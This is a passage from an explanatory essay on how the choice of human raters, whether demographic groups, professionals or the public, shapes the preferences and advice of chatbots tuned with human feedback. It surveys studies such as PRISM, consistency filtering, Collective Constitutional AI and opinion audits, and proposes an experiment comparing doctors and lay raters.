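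The ranking of models depended on whose ratings Kirk and colleagues counted. Cohere's Command came first overall but fell to fifth in at least one region. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, a small version of Meta's Llama dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

Some of this movement is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings among the leading models. People in different regions may also have asked about different things. Zephyr, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when participants could ask anything, so if people in one region asked more political questions, they could rank it higher without having different tastes.

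In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small group from their US sample, took the model it rated highest as its choice for everyone, and measured how well that model suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative participants. Groups of 100 White participants chose models that suited the whole sample slightly better than the representative groups' choices did, but suited people who weren't White less well.

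Even the most popular model in the US sample came first only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it beside up to three others. A developer that releases one chatbot for everyone therefore has to disappoint many people, and the choice of raters affects which people it disappoints.

PRISM records education, but Kirk and colleagues didn't draw groups of graduates. Anyone with the data could repeat the exercise with 100 graduates and 100 people without degrees. This would be an easy first look at the effect of class, though it wouldn't test professional expertise, and PRISM's participants are more educated than the general population.

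*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with AI in how human PRISM's participants liked answers to sound. Participants generally preferred answers that sounded slightly less human, except in reply to greetings. The paper measured how human an answer sounds by using a language model to calculate how much more likely the text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said".

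Women, for example, did not reliably want a warmer chatbot than men. Replacing one demographic group of raters with another would therefore probably change a model's warmth little. But the result covers only tone, and education isn't among the characteristics Cheng and colleagues list. Groups that disagree strongly about abortion or immigration, the kind of subject PRISM encouraged people to discuss, can still have similar preferences for human-like tone.

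### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A developer can also change its pool of raters after hiring by dropping those who seem unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

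Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. Raters who were more consistent than the median scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did, so a chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more often. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train one, and they leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

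Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, while the scores of someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary widely in either direction. Filtering for consistency would then keep the strictest people even if their judgment were no better. Researchers could test whether people who give very low scores are equally consistent.

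Such a filter could plausibly favor practiced professionals, since people who grade answers every day are more likely to have settled rules. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer the same score for boundaries would pass almost any consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable, and only a different kind of test will detect the difference.

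But their own results give little support to the worry. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a filter wouldn't obviously remove one kind of person. However, a sample of 100 could easily miss small effects, and it is too small to show much about any particular profession. Professionals aren't always consistent either. The pathologists, for example, often changed their own diagnoses of atypia. A developer could settle the question for its own data by comparing the share of professionals before and after filtering.

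### Training the same model on different groups

The studies described so far examined only the ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also trained models on different groups' judgments. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI answers to questions related to gender, judging qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from each group.

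The groups' ratings differed to begin with. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. That figure is probably a difference in odds, which is what their statistical method normally yields, and the difference in probability would be smaller. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of rating an answer at or above a given level of toxicity, a man's chance would be about 45 percent.

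Small differences also appeared in the trained models. Versions trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 4.6. The effects were consistent across the seven models and limited to the quality that the participants had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

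Technical choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. This table compares their effects and includes two training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average.

| Change | Reduction in toxicity, percentage points |
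|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | 4.4 |
| Every rating kept, instead of the majority's view | 8.4 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, training on both qualities | 13.9 |

A developer that hired a more varied pool but kept only the majority's view could therefore lose more by discarding minority views than it gained from the variety. This supports part of the argument that instructions and methods matter more than raters. But the comparison depends on which groups the researchers chose. Men's and women's judgments overlap heavily, whereas cardiologists and crowdworkers might differ much more on a question about the heart.

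GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores agreed with human experts' in 85 percent of cases. Conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower. One explanation is that conservatives were satisfied with answers that GPT-4o-mini marked down. If so, the result partly measures how close each group's standard is to GPT-4o-mini's, and a grader with different standards might have scored the models trained on conservatives' ratings higher.

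The material also limits how widely the result applies. The answers came from a model without safety training, so they included more offensive text than a commercial chatbot normally produces, and questions about gender may divide men and women more than questions about taxes do. Still, the experiment shows that changing the raters can change a model even when the answers they rate stay the same.

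A small number of comparisons may be enough to change a model. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on only 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-sounding answer, and the model's answers became noticeably less human-like. They selected the pairs for that purpose, so the result applies less to an ordinary dataset, where such pairs are mixed with many others. Still, a company that buys a few hundred expert comparisons on one subject should not assume that they are too few to matter.

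### Giving the public a say

Some developers have asked the public to suggest rules for a model as well as rate its answers. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment of 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to compare answers during training. It trained one model on the public's list and another on principles the company had chosen. The two lists overlapped by roughly half.

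The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on a test of social stereotypes, and the two had similar political leanings and were about equally capable in language and mathematics. The comparison is fairly clean because the source of the principles was the main difference between the models. But participants wrote rules and never judged the model's answers, so the result is better evidence about who should write a rubric than about who should choose between two replies. Anthropic also decided how to turn thousands of votes into a usable list of principles.

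OpenAI's collective alignment work, published in 2025, used the public's judgments to inform company policy rather than directly as training data. About 1,000 people from a range of countries judged possible answers to questions involving values, and OpenAI compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The choices mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others. In Coyne's terms, the public's judgments were closer to evidence about opinion than to authority, since OpenAI kept the final decision.

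Meta's Community Alignment project surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found, according to Ali and colleagues, that answers from 21 leading models varied much less than people's preferences did. This limits what any pool of raters can do, because raters can't choose an outlook that none of the answers express. Suppose someone in India wants advice that puts family duty first, but both answers recommend personal independence. They will choose by something else, such as clearer writing or a kinder tone, and the developer will learn nothing about family duty. The project's researchers proposed ways to generate more varied answers.

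This applies to experts too. A developer could hire physicians from 60 countries and lose much of the variety in their views by showing them two versions of the same American advice. Rubrics avoid part of the problem because the people who write them can ask for something that none of the model's answers contains.

### Audits of finished models

Most people can't run these experiments because they have no access to a company's raters or training, but they can question the finished chatbot. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of different groups. The newer OpenAI models, which were tuned on human feedback, answered more like liberal, educated and higher-income Americans than models without that tuning did.

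This is what we would expect if well-educated raters had passed on their views. But few of the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American, so it isn't obvious why they would have taught a model the views of wealthy American liberals in particular.

More recent work tests the advice models give rather than their answers to poll questions, partly because those answers can be a poor guide to what a model recommends. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people which action they preferred. When the people split evenly, each model still gave the same recommendation more than 90 percent of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time.

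Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out the balanced answers that chatbots often give. That may make each model look more one-sided than it would in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why models from competing companies chose the same side. One possible reason is that the companies share raters through suppliers such as Mercor, but they also train on much of the same internet text.

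One of the dilemmas shows how hard it is to trace a recommendation to its source. A manager whose team fears layoffs is just as frightened as they are, and asks whether to admit it. Nine people in ten said to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it because "authentic vulnerability" builds trust. This sounds like advice from a management course, and professionals who have taken such courses may well have rewarded it. But the model could also have given the same recommendation because Anthropic wanted it to encourage openness, or because it learned the idea from management books before any rater saw its answers.

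*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists several presumptions behind RLHF, including that a model's preferences come only from the data its developer collected for that purpose. This is very doubtful, because a model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, much of it by educated professional writers. It could therefore sound like a graduate even if no graduate had ever rated it.

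Comparing a model before and after tuning removes some of this uncertainty, but tuning involves much more than raters' choices. The company also selects the questions, writes the instructions, decides what the model should refuse to answer and often adds judgments by other AI models. An audit can show that a model's opinions changed during tuning, but not which of these influences changed them. Isolating the raters' effect is even harder when comparing two companies' models, since almost everything differs between them.

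Audits are a weak basis for blaming or crediting expert raters, but they are still useful for users. Someone deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice about layoffs needs to know that it differs from what most people would say, whatever the reason.

### The missing experiment

The best way to test whether expert raters change a model's values would be to train one copy of the model on experts' preferences and another on lay people's, then compare the values the two express. A brief search found no such study, though one may exist that is described in other terms, and AI companies may have run the comparison without publishing it.

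Existing studies only partly test whether changing the raters changes the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers and other graduates preferred different passages, but didn't train a model on each group's choices. Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings, but didn't compare groups by education or profession. Researchers have trained Qwen3 on HealthBench rubrics written by physicians, but haven't trained a second version on rubrics written by lay people.

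A research group with an open model could do the whole experiment. Doctors and lay people would choose between the same pairs of medical answers, with the same instructions, pay and time. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each set of choices. They would also train two copies on separate halves of the lay people's choices, to see how much two models can differ by chance when the same kind of people rated the answers.

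All the copies would then answer two sets of new questions. One set would have known answers, such as the survival rate after a certain treatment. The other would call for advice where the facts are clear but people's values differ, such as whether a patient should accept three more months of chemotherapy. If the copy trained on doctors' ratings gave more accurate survival rates but also recommended treatment more often, the developer could keep doctors as raters for the factual answers and have a broader group rate the advice.
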